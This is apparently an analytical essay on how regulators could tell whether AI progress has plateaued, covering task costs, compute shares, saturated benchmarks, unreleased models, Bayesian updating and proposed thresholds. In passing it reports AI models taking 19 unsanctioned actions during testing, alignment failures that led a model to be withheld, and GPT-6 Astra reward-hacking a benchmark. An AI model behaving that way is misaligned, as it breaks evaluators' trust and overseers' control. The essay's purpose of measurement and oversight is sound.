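If an attempt at a task costs $0.20, a check costs $4 and 80% of attempts succeed, a completed task costs $5.25. Researchers at Epoch AI, whose work Stewart summarises, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the previous three years. A 13-fold fall in the price of an attempt would reduce the cost of a completed task only to $5.02. Raising the success rate to 95% instead would reduce it to $4.42, and dropping the check would reduce it to about $0.25 if customers noticed the failures and asked again. A sharp fall in the price of completed work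 could therefore mean that operators have stopped checking it, in which case deployment and risk would rise together.

Prices also give some information about capability. Part of the 13-fold fall comes from better methods, which let smaller models match older, larger ones. If those methods stopped improving, the fall would slow towards the rate at which chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year on the figures used earlier. List prices are a poor way to track this slowdown. For example, TecAdmin reports that Google planned to double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon after an introductory period of about three weeks.

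Another useful sign is how developers divide computing between training models and running them. In a plateau, they would have less reason to train and more customers to serve. Epoch AI estimates this division for the largest developers, as *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts the share for running models at roughly two thirds in 2026, but this is a secondary figure and deserves little weight.

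A rise in the share of computing used to run models does not necessarily mean that training has slowed. Suppose total computing grows 2.5-fold in a year while the share for training falls from a half to a third. Developers would still have 1.67 times as much computing for training as before, so the absolute amount is a better signal than the share. Training and use are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model repeatedly to see what works.

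Incident reports could help show whether capabilities are still advancing or have levelled off. During rapid progress, many serious incidents involve capabilities that earlier models lacked. The break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions both happened while people were testing very capable new models. In a plateau with mass deployment, most incidents would repeat familiar failures in models that had been in service for years, and their number would grow with the amount of work agents did. Totals alone can mislead because they also rise when a new law requires reporting or an agency first adds a question about AI, as the FBI did.

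### False plateaus

A benchmark near its ceiling can make improvement look small. A model that goes from 90% to 95% makes half as many mistakes, but its score rises by only five points. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly still scores only 95%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test near its ceiling, made up of problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so many of them that the researchers could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. They had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

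METR's main measure ran into the same difficulty in 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier task set, because the set had too few long tasks to tell very capable models apart. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. A chart can also go flat because nobody has added to it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it may measure models late or skip some releases because its capacity is limited. According to Metavert, the latest update logged as of 6 October was from 8 May, so the chart was missing Astra and several other important models.

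Public measurements also miss models that developers don't release. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because of its agents' behavior. It also pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before release over alignment failures, as *AI #188* by thezvi reported. Customers who had received GPT-6 Astra in September got version 6.2 on 17 November. If OpenAI had waited two years instead of two months, public indexes might have shown a plateau even though the company had already built a newer model.

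Anthropic's unreleased models measurably affected METR's results. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the data included three internal models that were better than any available to the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some developers also release a model to only a few customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, is available only to approved security customers.

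A pause in training and a decision to withhold a finished model look alike from outside, but only the pause makes capability itself level off for a while. Withholding a model limits what ordinary criminals can use, but not what the company and its chosen customers can use. A police force preparing for AI fraud would therefore care most about public models, while someone worried about concentrated power or a takeover needs to know about private ones too.

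Progress can also shift from models to the software around them, or to groups of agents working together. Testing every model with the same simple tools would miss this, and always using the best tools would not show where the gains came from. Evaluators could therefore test each model twice, once with tools that stay fixed for years and once with the best tools available at the time. If only the second score rose, the base models would have levelled off but their effects would still be growing.

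In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed the measure as a way to follow and pace progress, according to the newsletter *AI #197* by thezvi. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The measure isolates pretraining, the early stage of training, because reinforcement learning and outside software come later. If perplexity stopped falling, that would be good evidence that pretraining had reached a limit, but models could still improve through later training. Companies would also have to test on the same private text, since a model predicts text it has already seen unusually well.

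### False progress

Benchmark scores can keep rising during a plateau if developers train models on similar questions or if the questions leak onto the internet. Reward hacking can raise scores too. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, based on a board game. The usual protection is to write new questions after the models are finished. If a new model beats an old one on familiar tests but not on questions that neither developer could have seen, much of the apparent progress probably comes from training on similar or leaked questions.

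Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, even when nobody has trained AI for them. OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. At Google, AI had an 80% success rate on tasks that took people about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's earlier trend would imply.

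Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold difference, which supports his view that messy work is harder for AI.

His evidence on the rate of progress is less convincing because the tasks change with the models. When an assistant improves, researchers give it harder problems, so its success rate on 15-minute tasks could stay the same even though it has become much more useful. To separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks, a company could save a few hundred real requests each year and give them to every later model. It would have to keep them out of the training data, which is difficult when the requests come from its own systems.

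### How much two slow years should change the estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a plateau has begun at 20%, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Over the next two years, the ECI grows slowly. The regulator believes this had a 70% chance of happening in a plateau and a 10% chance otherwise, so the evidence is seven times likelier under a plateau. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by that ratio:

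1/4 × 7 = 7/4.

Odds of 7 to 4 correspond to a probability of 7/11, or about 64%. The regulator should now consider a plateau more likely than not but still take the alternative seriously.

The result depends heavily on how often slow growth happens for other reasons. If ordinary progress would produce two slow years 25% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.8 and the probability of a plateau reaches only 41%. A lull of a few months, like the one in summer 2026, might be only 1.3 times as likely in a plateau as under ordinary progress, which would raise a 20% probability to about 25%.

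Suppose METR's time horizons also grow slowly for those two years, and that this, considered alone, is also seven times more likely in a plateau. Multiplying the odds by seven again would be wrong, because the signals are not independent. They are based on many of the same models and tend to move together. Epoch AI found that the ECI and METR's horizons both sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Treating the signals as independent would give odds of 49 to 4, or a 92% probability of a plateau, and a third such signal would raise that to almost 99%.

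The ratio for the second signal should be calculated given the first. If the ECI has risen slowly without a plateau, perhaps because companies are withholding their best models, METR's public horizons will probably grow slowly for the same reason. Suppose that, given the slow ECI, the chance of slow horizon growth is 95% in a plateau and 80% otherwise. The second ratio is then about 1.2, and the probability of a plateau rises only from 64% to about 68%.

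Evidence that tests the rival explanation is much more valuable. Outside evaluators could check whether the leading companies have much stronger unreleased models. Suppose the evaluators had an 80% chance of finding none if a plateau had begun, and a 20% chance if it had not. Finding none would multiply the odds of a plateau by four, raising its probability from 64% to about 88%. Finding such a model would lower it to about 30%. One inspection could therefore be more informative than several additional public benchmarks.

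### Thresholds for shifting priorities

In the earlier budget example, resilience became the better single investment once the chance of a plateau passed 50%, or 83% if plateaus often ended early. A probability of 64% lies between these figures, which supports moving some money to resilience while keeping a substantial research programme.

Governments should choose their thresholds before the evidence arrives, because many people will want a particular answer. Developers have reason to deny that progress has stopped when they are raising money, and to announce it when they oppose regulation. The following thresholds are proposals based on recent rates of change, and better data would justify adjusting them.

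| Signal | Reading in 2026 | Reading that would support a shift |
|---|---|---|
| ECI record | 174 in November | Rises by less than 8 points in two years |
| 80% time horizon | About four hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Less than doubles in two years, on tasks long enough to measure it |
| New tests | Strong on checkable work, weak on judgment | New models do no better than two-year-old ones on questions written after both |
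| Unreleased models | Three at Anthropic beat every public model | Outside evaluators find none that is much stronger |
| Hours of agent work | No count, but capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year | At least double each year |
| Price per completed task | No standard measure | Keeps falling although the best models barely improve |
| Incidents | Major cases involved tests of new models | Most serious cases repeat known failures |

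The limit of 8 points is half the ECI's pace before April 2024, so a return to that older pace would not trigger it. After one slow year, governments should arrange to inspect the leading developers, which costs little. They should move substantial money only after two slow years, a poor result on fresh questions and an inspection that does not find a much stronger model. If the ECI then rose by 7 points within six months, its usual pace since late 2024, they should reopen the decision immediately.

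The deployment thresholds should apply whether or not models are improving. If hours of agent work double every year, regulators need better monitoring, limits on permissions and tested fallbacks. Waiting for proof of a plateau before preparing for mass deployment would waste several years. A government that overspent on resilience would still have systems that work during an outage. Dismissing its specialists in controlling advanced AI would be a more serious mistake, because replacing them could take years.

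### Who could collect the missing data

Companies that host models are best placed to count hours of agent work, since they already measure usage for billing. Regulators could ask them for totals by broad type of permission, without collecting anyone's messages. National statistics offices could add questions about unsupervised AI to their business surveys. Those surveys would also reach firms that run open-weight models on their own computers, where hosting companies can't measure usage.

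METR and Epoch AI could keep measuring capability, but METR's missing updates show the risk of depending on a small organisation. Government institutes could share the work if they had access to the models, though that access may depend on politics. In October, thezvi's list of the week's news included the White House cutting off the UK's AISI.

Evaluators working inside the companies could assess unreleased models. OpenAI has said it will allow some form of this, according to *AI #197*. But such access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a reasonable compromise, every leading developer could let evaluators publish one figure each quarter, the gap between its best internal model and its best public one on an agreed set of tests. This would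 reveal little about how the company trains its models.

Developers could also publish more. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI, whose monthly data on real research tasks he used to question the benchmarks. OpenAI has asked its competitors to publish their perplexity figures as well. A public body would need to gather the companies' incident reports and record how long each model had been in service, which would show whether the harm came from new models or ones that had long been in use.
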